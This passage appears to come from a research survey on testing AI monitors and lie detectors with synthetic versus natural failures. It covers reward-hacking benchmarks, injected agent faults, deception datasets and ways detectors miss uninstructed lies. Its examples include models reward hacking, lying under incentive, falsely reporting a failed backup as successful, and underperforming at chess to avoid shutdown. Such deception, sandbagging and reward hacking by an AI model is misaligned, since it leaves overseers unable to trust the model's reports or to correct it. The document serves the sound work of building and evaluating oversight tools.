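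A tester can compare synthetic failures with natural ones by checking whether they look alike, whether monitors rank in the same order on both, and whether a monitor catches the same share of each. Synthetic failures can pass one check and fail another. Suppose monitor A catches 95% of synthetic hacks and 60% of natural ones, and monitor B catches 85% and 40%. A ranks ahead of B on both kinds, but the synthetic hacks overstate A's catch rate by 35 percentage points and B's by 45. The synthetic results are therefore enough for a developer to choose between the two monitors, but not to decide whether A is good enough to rely on.

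### Whether synthetic failures look natural

In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made 9,533 synthetic failures of multi-agent systems, in which several language models work on a task together. They took successful runs and had a language model tamper with one or more of the agents, either by altering an agent's input or by replacing its output with a faulty one. They kept a run only if the whole system then failed. They used 14 kinds of error from a taxonomy based on more than 150 natural failures.

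To check how realistic the transcripts were, Kong and colleagues removed clues such as timestamps and file paths, then converted each transcript into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average embedding of the synthetic failures was 0.521 from the average for one set of natural failures and 0.398 from the average for another. The two natural sets were 0.490 apart. The silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they are well separated, was 0.11 for synthetic against natural failures. They conclude that the synthetic failures differ from natural ones about as much as natural sets differ from each other.

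This is weak evidence that the errors themselves are realistic. Most of the text in an altered transcript is ordinary output from the agents, so the embedding mainly reflects the task and how the agents talk. An implausible error in one message would hardly change it.

The same study suggests that the synthetic failures still differed from natural ones. Kong and colleagues trained language models on the synthetic failures to identify which agent had gone wrong and how. Performance on new synthetic failures kept improving with more passes over the training data, but performance on Who&When, a set of 184 failures annotated by people, peaked after two passes and then fell. Kong and colleagues attribute the fall to the model learning the style of the synthetic data, which would not have hurt performance if the natural failures had the same style.

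A more demanding check is to train a classifier to tell synthetic transcripts from natural ones and test it on held-out transcripts. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean it found no usable difference. The classifier can be as simple as the surface-only predictor used to look for label leakage. Both kinds of transcript should come from the same tasks, or the classifier may only learn to tell the tasks apart.

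Kong and colleagues also had three experts classify the errors in 100 synthetic transcripts. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.85 and with the intended labels at 0.81. This agreement confirms that the labels are accurate, but an error can be easy to label because it is exaggerated.

### Whether monitors keep their order

Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, tested language models on finding the cause of faults in databases. The models look for faults in data systems instead of misconduct by an AI, but the comparison is the same. Kwok and colleagues injected faults into working systems and also collected real incidents, keeping those whose symptoms they could reproduce before the fix and not after it. They made two comparisons with three models each:

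| Comparison | Model | Correct on injected faults | Correct on real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 real incidents | GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |
| 40 real incidents | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 97% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% | 5% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 0% |

The models ranked in the same order on injected and real faults in both comparisons. In the smaller comparison, the two sets shared no fault types. Nearly all the real incidents came from logic that did not match what the user wanted, while the injected faults included duplicate records, renamed columns and wrong links between tables. The matching order is encouraging given how different the faults were.

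However, with only three models, the two orders would still match one time in six if they were unrelated. The order of the bottom two models on the real incidents is also uncertain, because DeepSeek solved two of the 40 and Gemini solved none. Kwok and colleagues say that the results do not guarantee that rankings will carry over in general.

Kong and colleagues tested eight large models, without extra training, on 600 synthetic failures and on the natural failures in Who&When. Each model received an F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of the true errors that it finds. For naming the faulty agent, the rank correlation between the synthetic and natural scores is 0.83, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation is only 0.31 for naming both the agent and the type of error. GPT-4.1, for example, came third on the synthetic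 failures and seventh on the natural ones.

Part of this disagreement is probably noise. The eight models' scores for the full diagnosis ranged only from 5.6% to 7.9% on the synthetic failures, so small differences could change their ranking. The error types in Who&When are also uncertain because Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned them from written explanations, though the correlation for naming the agent doesn't depend on those types.

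Synthetic failures are therefore more useful for separating monitors that differ a lot than for choosing between close competitors. Confirming a close result takes many natural failures. If one monitor catches 60% of natural failures and another catches 50%, a tester needs about 380 failures per monitor to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing both monitors on the same failures usually reduces that number, because they tend to miss the same ones.

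### Whether detection rates match

In the database results, the rates changed substantially even though the order stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 28 percentage points higher on the real incidents than on the synthetic ones, while DeepSeek's was 36 points lower. Applying the same correction to every synthetic score, such as subtracting 20 points, would not have predicted both results.

Whether models do better on synthetic or natural failures can also depend on the question. All eight large models tested by Kong and colleagues were better at naming the faulty agent in natural failures but worse at naming the type of error. GPT-4o mini's scores, for instance, rose from 38.5% on synthetic failures to 47.4% on natural ones for agents, but fell from 20.0% to 5.3% for error types. The synthetic runs averaged 2.6 injected errors each, so differences in the number of errors may explain part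 of the change.

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) built a program that checks the results software tools return to an agent. It learns rules from normal runs, such as that a price is always positive, and flags any result that breaks one. On a benchmark that injects its own faults, it flagged 79.6% of the faulty results and 1.39% of the clean ones.

They then tried faults based on a published account of silent failures in a production system. The person who specified these faults did not know the program's rules. The program caught the fault in 35 of 76 runs (46%) with one agent model and 34 of 75 (45%) with another. The drop from 79.6% is approximate, because the earlier figure counts tool results rather than runs. These faults are also still synthetic, because Panthi and Abdelfattah decided where to put them and how often each kind occurred.

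They also ran the program on 53,078 natural responses recorded from 427 public tools. They learned the rules from some responses and checked others, of which the program flagged 0.80%. The flagged responses included error messages inside responses marked as successful. But nobody determined which flags were correct or how many faulty responses the program had missed, so the 0.80% is an alarm rate and not a detection rate.

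The alarms also had different causes from those in the main experiments. About 62% came from fields that had not appeared in the responses used for learning, and very few came from rules about values, such as that prices must be positive. A tool can add a field for legitimate reasons, so many of the new-field alarms could be false.

For reward hacking, Li and colleagues' HackBench has 41 transcripts with natural hacks and 128 with synthetic ones. The language model GLM-5.2 made the synthetic hacks by inserting hacking commands into transcripts of real research runs and updating any later output that the commands would have affected. Two other models checked the results, and people settled the models' disagreements.

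A monitor then had to list the commands that made up the hack. This is difficult because only one of the 264 commands in a typical transcript is part of a hack. Claude Opus 5 had the best average F1 score, 64.9%, followed by Muse Wonder with 61.5%.

HackBench's main results combine synthetic and natural hacks, and only 24% of the transcripts contain natural ones. An overall score of 64.9% could come from 70% on synthetic hacks and 49% on natural ones, or from 60% on synthetic hacks and 80% on natural ones. The overall scores therefore can't show whether natural hacks are harder for monitors to detect. They also don't show how often a monitor would wrongly flag an honest agent, because all 169 transcripts contain a hack.

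Even separate scores would need careful interpretation, because Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to find candidates for the natural set. The human auditors never saw any hacks it missed. The hacks in the natural set are therefore probably easier to detect than natural hacks in general, especially for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also one of the monitors tested.

### When several things change at once

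In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) brought together 11 public datasets on reward hacking and tested language models as detectors on six of them. Two of the six, MALT and TRACE, contain long transcripts of agents using tools over many turns. The four strongest detectors with results on all six datasets were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other four. The accuracy of Qwen 3.5 Flash, for example, fell from 96.1% to 80.2%. The share of hacks that these detectors caught fell more, by 24.7 to 28.4 points.

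The drop may not come from the difference between artificial and realistic examples. Quan and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because the two groups of datasets also differ in task, length, tool format, kinds of hack, how researchers obtained the hacks and how they verified the labels, any of which could explain it. The groups also don't separate synthetic failures from natural ones, since MALT contains both natural and prompted behaviour and TRACE simulates the tools. Not every detector did worse on MALT and TRACE, as the weakest, GPT-5 Nano, was 9.4 points more accurate on them.

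MALT could provide a better comparison. RH-Detect records whether each hack arose without an explicit instruction or was deliberately elicited by researchers, so a tester could compare the two kinds within MALT, where the format is the same. The tester would have to remove any instruction to hack from the transcripts, since it would reveal the answer to the monitor.

To isolate the effect of a hack's origin, a tester can match each natural hack with a synthetic one. The tester finds an honest run by the same agent on the same task and inserts a hack of the same type, with about the same number of commands and at a similar point. Both transcripts go to the monitor in the same format, and the same people check the labels for both.

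Suppose a tester makes 40 such pairs. The monitor catches both hacks in 30 pairs, only the synthetic one in seven, only the natural one in one, and neither in two. Its detection rates are 92.5% for synthetic hacks and 77.5% for natural ones. The evidence for a difference comes only from the eight pairs with different results, and a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur by chance 7% of the time. So even with good matching, 40 pairs may be too few to confirm a gap of 15 percentage points.

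The tester can look for the cause of any gap by having the editing model rewrite each natural hack in place, without changing what it does. If the monitor then catches more of the natural hacks, it is probably responding to the editing model's way of writing. If the rate stays at 77.5%, the cause more likely lies in when and how agents hack.

Sometimes matching isn't possible. If an agent cheats mainly on tasks it cannot solve, there may be no successful honest runs on those tasks. The alternative is to fit a statistical model that adjusts for task, length and type of hack, but this fails if the natural and synthetic transcripts don't overlap on those variables, for instance if every natural transcript is longer than every synthetic one.

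### Reweighting by type of failure

One difference is easy to correct. Synthetic sets often contain equal numbers of each type of failure, and natural failures rarely do. If $r_k$ is the monitor's detection rate on synthetic failures of type *k*, and $w_k$ is the share of natural failures that are of that type, the predicted rate on natural failures is

$$\sum_k w_k r_k.$$

This is the same calculation as weighting combinations of attributes by their natural frequencies, but here the weights apply to types of failure.

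Suppose a monitor catches 92% of synthetic hacks but only 18 of 30 natural ones, or 60%. The synthetic hacks are half type A, of which it catches 96%, and half type B, of which it catches 88%. Natural hacks are 20% type A and 80% type B. The prediction is then

$$0.2 \times 96\% + 0.8 \times 88\% = 89.6\%.$$

The different mix explains 2.4 of the 32 points between 92% and 60%. Chance alone is unlikely to account for the other 29.6 points, because the 95% interval for the natural rate runs from about 42% to 75%, well below the predicted 89.6%. No other mix of the two types would explain much more of the gap, because the prediction can't fall below 88%.

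The tester next looks at each type separately. With this mix, six of the 30 natural hacks are type A and 24 are type B. If the monitor caught five of the type A hacks and 13 of the type B hacks, most of its misses are type B, and the tester can read those 11 transcripts to find out how they differ from the synthetic ones. Six cases are too few to estimate the catch rate for type A precisely.

The mix of faults can matter much more when the detection rates are further apart. With one agent model, Panthi and Abdelfattah's program caught 25 of 30 faults that were visible in a structured value, such as a number or a status, but only six of 27 that corrupted the text inside a plausible string. If 90% of natural faults were the first kind and 10% the second, the predicted detection rate would be 77%, and with the shares reversed, 28%. The overall rate of 46% comes from a roughly even mix of eight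 types, so it predicts performance in use only if those types are about equally common there.

Reweighting can't predict how often the monitor will catch a natural type that is missing from the synthetic set. Suppose that 20% of natural hacks belong to a new type, and that the monitor is predicted to catch 89.6% of the rest. It might catch none of the new type or all of it, so the predicted overall catch rate is anywhere from 71.7% to 91.7%. Reweighting was impossible in the smaller comparison by Kwok and colleagues because the two sets shared no types.

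The calculation also relies on people assigning natural failures to types in the same way as the synthetic ones. The types may be too broad. "Fabricated results" could mean a file of invented numbers in the synthetic set and one quietly altered figure in the natural set, and the calculation would treat them as equally easy to catch.

### Errors that match in content but not in context

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) compared injected and natural errors with the task and format held constant. They wanted to teach small language models to correct their own mistakes in multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. They inserted wrong steps into some correct step-by-step solutions, following each with a statement that there had been a mistake and then the correct step. One in five training solutions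 contained one to four such errors.

The researchers designed the synthetic errors to resemble those that models make naturally. To check the match for multiplication, they collected 100 solutions with natural errors from each of three models and generated 10,000 synthetic errors for the step where each solution first went wrong. Between 95% and 99% of the natural errors appeared, digit for digit, among the synthetic ones. Many also appeared often. For Qwen2.5, 70% of the natural errors each made up more than 15% of the synthetic errors generated for that step.

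Wu and colleagues then gave the trained models solutions that stopped just after an error and checked whether they recognised the error and corrected it. The natural errors came from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions. Recognition was much worse for natural errors in nearly every case:

| Model and task | Recognised synthetic errors | Recognised natural errors |
|---|---|---|
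| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Recognising an error did not always lead to correcting it. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the synthetic errors but only 40% of the natural ones. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the wrong step.

Wu and colleagues' explanation is that natural errors depend on context. They placed the synthetic errors at random, so most fell on steps the model could easily have got right. When a model checks a step that it got wrong itself, it is likely to get that step wrong again. A synthetic error and a natural one can therefore contain the same digits but differ greatly in how easily that model recognises them.

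The gap in the table may overstate the effect of an error's origin, because the models had trained on synthetic errors but not on natural ones, and some of their success with synthetic errors could come from that training. Wu and colleagues measured the match in content only for multiplication, so it is unconfirmed for Sudoku, where the largest drop occurred.

The explanation applies most directly when a model monitors itself or a closely related model, since a monitor built on a different model may not share the agent's mistakes. Natural hacks also probably follow from earlier events in the run. An agent may start to cheat after several honest attempts have failed, and give reasons that make the shortcut sound acceptable. A hack inserted at a random point in a successful run has no such lead-up, which could make it easier to notice.

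### Training on synthetic failures and testing with them

In Wu and colleagues' main result, adding synthetic errors to the training data raised accuracy by less than five points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it raised accuracy by roughly 10 points for two of the models and did not help the third. Synthetic errors could still be useful for testing, because a test set only has to reveal which monitors are better or where they fail, whereas training helps only if what the model learns carries over to natural errors. But the study's recognition rates, which are the results that bear on testing, show that a test with synthetic errors alone would have been far too optimistic.

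Training and testing on failures from the same source makes the problem worse. Training on synthetic failures raised Qwen2.5-14B's score for naming the faulty agent from 35.8% to 76.5% on Kong and colleagues' synthetic failures, but only from 49.9% to 51.1% on the natural ones. Qwen3-8B gained 43 points on the synthetic failures and 18 on the natural ones, so training on synthetic data can help with natural failures, but the synthetic score doesn't reliably predict how much.

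Quan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a small detector, Qwen3.5-4B. When they trained it on examples from all six datasets, its AUROC on new examples from the same datasets was 0.997. When they left out one dataset at a time and tested on that one, the average was 0.895, compared with 0.859 without any training. On School of Reward Hacks, training on the other five datasets lowered the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.729.

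A developer who trains a monitor on synthetic failures should therefore test it on failures from a different source, even when no natural ones are available. The source includes the editing model, the instructions it received and the original transcripts. Changing only the random seed would not change the style of the failures.

### Artificial faults in software testing

Software engineers have studied a similar question for decades. In mutation testing, a program makes small changes to working code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". Engineers count how many of the changed versions, called mutants, their tests detect, hoping that tests that detect more mutants will also detect more real faults.

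*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared mutants, which are small faults deliberately added to code, with 357 real faults from five open-source programs. Sets of tests that detected more mutants were also more likely to detect the real faults, even after allowing for how much of the code the tests ran. But 17% of the real faults had no connection with any mutants, for instance because the faulty code used the wrong algorithm, which no small change could imitate.

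Papadakis, Shin and colleagues challenged the strength of this relation in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018). Larger sets of tests detect more mutants and more real faults simply because they are larger. Among sets of the same size, the paper found only weak correlations, although the sets that detected the most mutants still did significantly better on real faults than randomly chosen ones. Just and others replied in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020) that size is not a confounder and that holding it fixed creates unrealistic comparisons.

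The equivalent of size for a monitor is how readily it raises an alarm. Monitors with low thresholds catch more failures of both kinds, so widely differing thresholds could by themselves produce a strong correlation between synthetic and natural detection rates. The tester can adjust the thresholds, as when matching invariance, this time until every monitor has the same rate of false alarms on honest transcripts, and then check whether the monitors that catch more synthetic failures still catch more natural ones.

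### Dividing the work between synthetic and natural cases

Given these results, it makes sense to use synthetic failures for development and keep natural ones for the final test. Synthetic failures are plentiful and their labels are known, so a developer can use thousands of them to compare prompts, look for types of hack the monitor misses and check whether a change has made the monitor worse. If a monitor misses a blatant inserted hack, the developer has found a fault to fix.

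Natural failures are too scarce to use up on choosing a monitor's prompt. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts on the same 30 natural hacks and keeps the best. If every prompt has a true catch rate of 60% and their results are independent, the best one will appear to catch about 74%. In practice, the prompts would tend to miss the same hacks, so the inflation would be smaller, but the developer would not know by how much.

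Kong and colleagues, for example, stopped training after two passes over the data, partly because performance on Who&When was best at that point. This was a sensible way to avoid overfitting to synthetic style, but it means their scores on Who&When are not a completely independent test. They could have avoided this by using one part of Who&When to choose the number of passes and reporting results on the rest.

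The same rule applies to thresholds. If the developer in the worked example lowered the threshold until the monitor caught 27 of the 30 natural hacks, they would need new natural cases to test whether the 90% catch rate holds. Missed hacks that the developer has studied belong in the development set, where they can serve as models for better synthetic hacks.

The number of natural cases limits how much the final test can establish. With 30 cases and a rate near 60%, the interval is about 33 percentage points wide. Narrowing it to 10 points would take about 370 cases, and few developers have that many confirmed hacks from one agent. Natural cases for lie detectors are also hard to collect because it is often difficult to confirm that a false statement was a lie.

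## Testing a detector when natural failures are rare or hard to label

No program can confirm that a model meant to deceive someone. The same false answer can be a lie, a mistake or a line in a role-play. People who test lie detectors therefore can't be sure of the labels, even on synthetic failures.

### Why deception is hard to confirm

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they need to test such a detector properly. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. A test needs cases known to be strategic deception and cases known to be honest, and labelling them requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

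Apparent deception may be only a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. One way to test this is to vary what the user believes. If a model gives the same false answer to a user who clearly already knows the truth, it is less likely to be planning to mislead that user.

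Role-play also makes the label uncertain. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included descriptions of the agent's posture and steady voice, as a short story would. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but the model may have been writing a character who lies, which isn't the same as lying. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher.

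A prompt can also change what the model believes. When the system prompt said that Gemini was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini kept to that identity through fairly extensive questioning. When the prompt instead asked Gemini to pretend to be Qwen, it returned to its usual identity once told to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues think the first prompt changed the model's belief about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was not a lie, even though it contradicted what Gemini says in other conversations.

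### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and conclude that all are useful but none is sufficient.

A tester can ignore intent and look for known falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, but the tester still has to establish what the model believes, so reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs cause the same problems. This approach also misses statements that are true but misleading, which *Telling FIBS* (2026) explicitly excludes from its definition of a falsehood.

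Labels can also come from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. If the reasoning contains a plan to deceive, the label is usually clear, and Smith and colleagues accept this method for current models. But the method labels any deception that isn't written down as honest, so a detector that reacts only to written plans to deceive would score perfectly on such a test. Future models may also leave their plans out of the reasoning.

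Developers can also train a chosen belief into a model and then have it deny that belief. This training sometimes fails, especially when the belief is implausible, so they still have to check whether it worked, using the same kind of evidence they would use for any other belief.

Studying deception in ordinary use has the advantage that agents act as well as talk, and their actions can contradict their statements. However, behaviour in a natural setting can have many other explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically there at all. Smith and colleagues still consider studying deception in ordinary use one of the most promising directions.

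Finally, a developer can train a detector on simple lies and hope that it also works on strategic ones. It might, but nobody can confirm this without the missing examples of strategic lies.

They also propose a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying sometimes pays, and only one of them has the lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half of the games, the detector is useful. The tester should repeat this with other games, in case the detector has only learned to recognise roles, as the surface classifiers did in the Werewolf study.

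### How wrong labels limit the score

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used test set for lie detectors. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, divided into seven datasets. One dataset uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. In that dataset, a response counts as a lie if the model answers correctly in neutral contexts but wrongly when the user appears to have a harmful purpose.

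In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had a language model review Llama 3.3 70B's responses in this dataset. The reviewing model disputed the official correct answer for 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies.

Suppose a share *a* of the labelled lies are really honest and a share *b* of the labelled honest responses are really lies. If the errors are otherwise random, the AUROC of a perfect detector is

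$$1 - \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

If every disputed label were wrong, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.765. The true limit is probably higher, because an error in the answer key doesn't always make the label wrong. For example, a model that believes a wrong answer and gives a different one under pressure is still lying. Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much the errors matter.

MASK labels a response by checking whether it contradicts one chosen fact. In one case, a church's staff know about a rodent infestation. The model admits that they know, but invents a pest control company and says the rodents are nowhere near the sanctuary. MASK labels this response honest, while an AI judge that read the whole transcript called it deceptive. Smith and colleagues often agreed with the judge in such cases. But if the judge's verdicts replace MASK's labels, the judge scores 100% by definition,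 and the test can't show whether another detector is better than the judge.

### Detectors trained on a model's own lies

Earlier detectors were often trained on lies that people or other models had written, which might explain why they failed on new kinds of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by collecting lies that models generated themselves. They built 12 settings and gathered about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. In one setting, a chess program learned that it would be shut down if it played too well. In another, a star marked a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and the model chose that answer and justified it without mentioning the star.

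To establish what the model believed, the researchers first asked it the question neutrally, then asked again under pressure. An answer that contradicted the neutral one was a candidate lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates using the correct answers and other background information, and about 25% of the labels changed. Many of the changes involved sycophancy, because adding a user's opinion to a question sometimes changes the answer at random, towards the opinion or away from it. The revised labels are still uncertain. One person checked at most ten examples in each of seven categories and agreed with GPT-5 on 60% to 100% of them.

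Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether a transcript contained a lie. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on the other half. AUROC on the trained types rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on new types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the same model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and combining more datasets did not help with new types.

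Random label errors can't explain this gap by themselves. If a quarter of the labels in each group were wrong at random, no detector could score above 0.75 on any type, but these detectors reached 0.95 on the types they were trained on. Label errors that follow a pattern are still possible, because a detector can learn that pattern along with the lies.

Large models did better without any training. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked about the transcripts. The labels may have raised these scores, because GPT-5 assigned them using definitions of lying that also appeared in several of the prompts. Some cases were also easy, since one setting explicitly instructed the model to lie. Even so, a developer should compare any specialised detector with a plain question to a large model. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), asking a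 censored model to classify its own response was a strong baseline.

Surface similarity between settings was a better predictor of whether a detector would transfer than the researchers' categories of lie. Training on denials of ability in a task with ASCII text helped detectors catch deliberate underperformance at chess, where the model also claimed to be less able than it was. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

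### Telling the explanations apart

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations, and different ones may apply to different settings.

One possible reason is that the model has no access to the cause of its own answer. The star may have determined the choice without influencing the explanation that followed, so the model would have no lie to report. Models did detect lies better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked about themselves, which supports this explanation, but a model in a role-play may also avoid breaking character when the question is about itself. A better test would fine-tune the model that lied and an unrelated model of similar ability as detectors, using the same transcripts. Lack of self-knowledge would be the likely cause if only the unrelated model worked on new types, but if both failed, the cause would have to be something else.

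Some of the answers labelled as lies may be reflexes. To check, the tester can ask each question many times with and without the pressure, and vary whether the user already knows the answer. The tester can then put answers that change at random, or stay false whatever the user knows, in a separate group. If a detector trained on the remaining lies does better on new types of lie, reflexes were probably part of the problem.

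The third explanation is that the pressure changed the model's belief, so the detector learned to recognise a change of context. The tester can check this by adding honest answers given under the same pressure. A detector that flags them as often as the lies is reacting to the context. The tester can also look in the pressured conversation for signs that the model still believes its neutral answer, such as an action that makes sense only if it does.

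### How much of the problem is artificial text

The models in this study generated the lies themselves, but the detectors failed on new types of lies anyway, so artificial text can't be the only reason detectors fail this way. The lies are still synthetic failures, because the researchers wrote the situations that produced them.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separates the origin of the text from the instruction to lie. It measures how often a detector scores a deceptive response above a truthful response to the same example. For lies that followed an instruction to deceive, the figure was 0.90 to 1.00. For lies without such an instruction, it was much lower:

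| Model | Detector trained on other text | Detector trained on the model's own text |
|---|---|---|
| 8B parameters | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 70B parameters | 0.53 | 0.72 |

Using the model's own text helped, particularly with the larger model, but the detectors remained far worse at finding uninstructed lies.

### Holding out whole types of lie

Liars' Bench shows how much the choice of training data can matter. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers. They followed each response with a question about whether it was deceptive, filled in the answer "No", and applied two probes to the result. One had trained on other data and the other on half of the dataset in question. These are their AUROCs for Mistral Small 24B, at the earlier of two layers tested:

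| Type of lie | Trained on other data | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Denying knowledge of hazardous answers | 0.42 | 0.94 |

The internal numbers therefore contain enough information to separate the labelled groups within each dataset, but the probe trained elsewhere could not use it. Surface features may also partly explain the high figures. For hazardous questions on Llama, Al Zami and colleagues report that just checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916.

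The tester should therefore hold out whole types of lie, and keep closely related types together in either the training set or the test set. If the ASCII denials were in the training set and the chess games in the test set, the detector would seem to generalise better than it does. The number of held-out types also limits how precise the result can be, however many transcripts there are. With six held-out types whose AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval for the average is about ±0.16. Reporting each type separately is more informative.

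A detector may transfer to a new language or model while responding to something other than the failure it is meant to detect. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe only on English lies and reported an AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The prompts for lies were longer than those for honest answers, so the study padded the honest prompts with filler until the lengths matched, but the prompts still differed in content. If the prompts for lies told the model to lie, the probe could have responded to that instruction in any language.

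### Varying belief, incentive and wording separately

Controlled variation can't supply certain labels, but it can show which part of a lie the detector responds to. Suppose an agent that looks after a server tells a user that last night's backup succeeded. The tester keeps this claim and varies three attributes in a factorial design:

- Belief: a log in the agent's context shows that the backup failed, or that it succeeded.
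- Incentive: the instructions say that failed backups will count against the agent, or don't mention consequences.
- Wording: the reply is defensive ("I can assure you the backup succeeded, so there is no need to check") or plain.

This gives eight combinations. The table shows how four hypothetical detectors would score them out of 100:

| Log | Incentive | Wording | Follows belief | Follows incentive | Follows wording | Needs belief and incentive |
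|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Yes | Defensive | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Failed | Yes | Plain | 80 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Failed | No | Defensive | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Failed | No | Plain | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Succeeded | Yes | Defensive | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Succeeded | Yes | Plain | 20 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Succeeded | No | Defensive | 20 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Succeeded | No | Plain | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

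A dataset that compares defensive lies told under pressure with plain honest answers contains only the top and bottom rows, so all four detectors would look perfect on it.

The right pattern depends on the detector's purpose. A detector of known falsehoods should have scores that depend only on the agent's belief. A detector of strategic deception should give high scores only when the agent has both a false claim and a reason to make it, which appears as a large interaction between belief and incentive. That pattern doesn't prove that the detector detects intent, because a reflex could depend on the same two conditions. A detector whose scores depend only on incentive will flag honest agents under pressure, and one whose scores depend on wording will miss calmly worded lies. A real detector will probably show a mixture of these patterns, so the effect sizes matter more than which column it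 resembles.

A monitor that can read the log could also catch the lie by comparing the log with the claim. *Telling FIBS* calls a falsehood contextual if the transcript alone reveals it and introspective if it doesn't. To test whether a detector can use the model's own knowledge, the tester has to replace the log with a fact the model learned in training.

### The combinations that are hard to build

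The hardest combinations to produce are the two in which the log shows a failure and the agent has no incentive to hide it, because models seldom say something they know is false without a reason. Instructing the model to lie would produce such a statement, but the detector might then respond to the instruction. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) looks for uninstructed cases by asking a complex question and then a simpler one that depends on the same fact. If only the simpler answer is right, the model may have misrepresented what it knew or lost track of the fact in the harder question, and the paper calls this result partial evidence.

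Defensive wording is also unusual from an honest agent with nothing at stake. The tester can write the replies and insert the same ones in every combination, so that the use of inserted text can't explain a difference between combinations. Because a detector may react differently to text the agent didn't generate, the tester should also check the results against the agent's own replies wherever it produces them unprompted.

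Lies told under an incentive are easy to collect, but the incentive may have led the model to role-play or changed what it believes. The model's actions can help show which beliefs it holds. If an agent claims that a backup succeeded and then quietly runs it again, it probably believes the first attempt failed. Cooney and colleagues used a similar check on models trained to deny knowing the user's gender. They asked for translations into languages whose grammar depends on gender and checked which form the model chose.

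Any such check restricts the test to lies that the check can reveal. Cooney and colleagues call this circular, because proving a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection. For their 13 trained models, they kept only cases where the belief appeared in the written reasoning. A judge that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and honest answers) of 0.82, while the median for the other three detectors was between 0.50 and 0.65. They acknowledge that this selection favoured the judge.

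If the check fails in some transcripts, the scores are ambiguous. Suppose a detector tracks the agent's belief perfectly, but the incentive changes that belief in half of the transcripts with a failed backup. The average score for the failed-backup transcripts would be 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50, and the tester might wrongly conclude that pressure weakens the detector. Reporting the transcripts with a confirmed belief separately would reveal the mistake.

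### Results from partial versions of the design

Al Zami and colleagues held the wording fixed by selecting replies that consisted only of "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They scored the replies along several directions in the model's activations, found by contrasting deceptive with honest role-play. The three main directions had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72, no better than the upper end of the range for random directions (0.733). Over the whole dataset, one of the three flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials of knowledge, so it was responding to the wording.

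Another direction came from comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. Its AUROC on the identical replies was 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral. It narrowly beat random directions on Qwen and did not beat them on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so topic may account for some of the difference.

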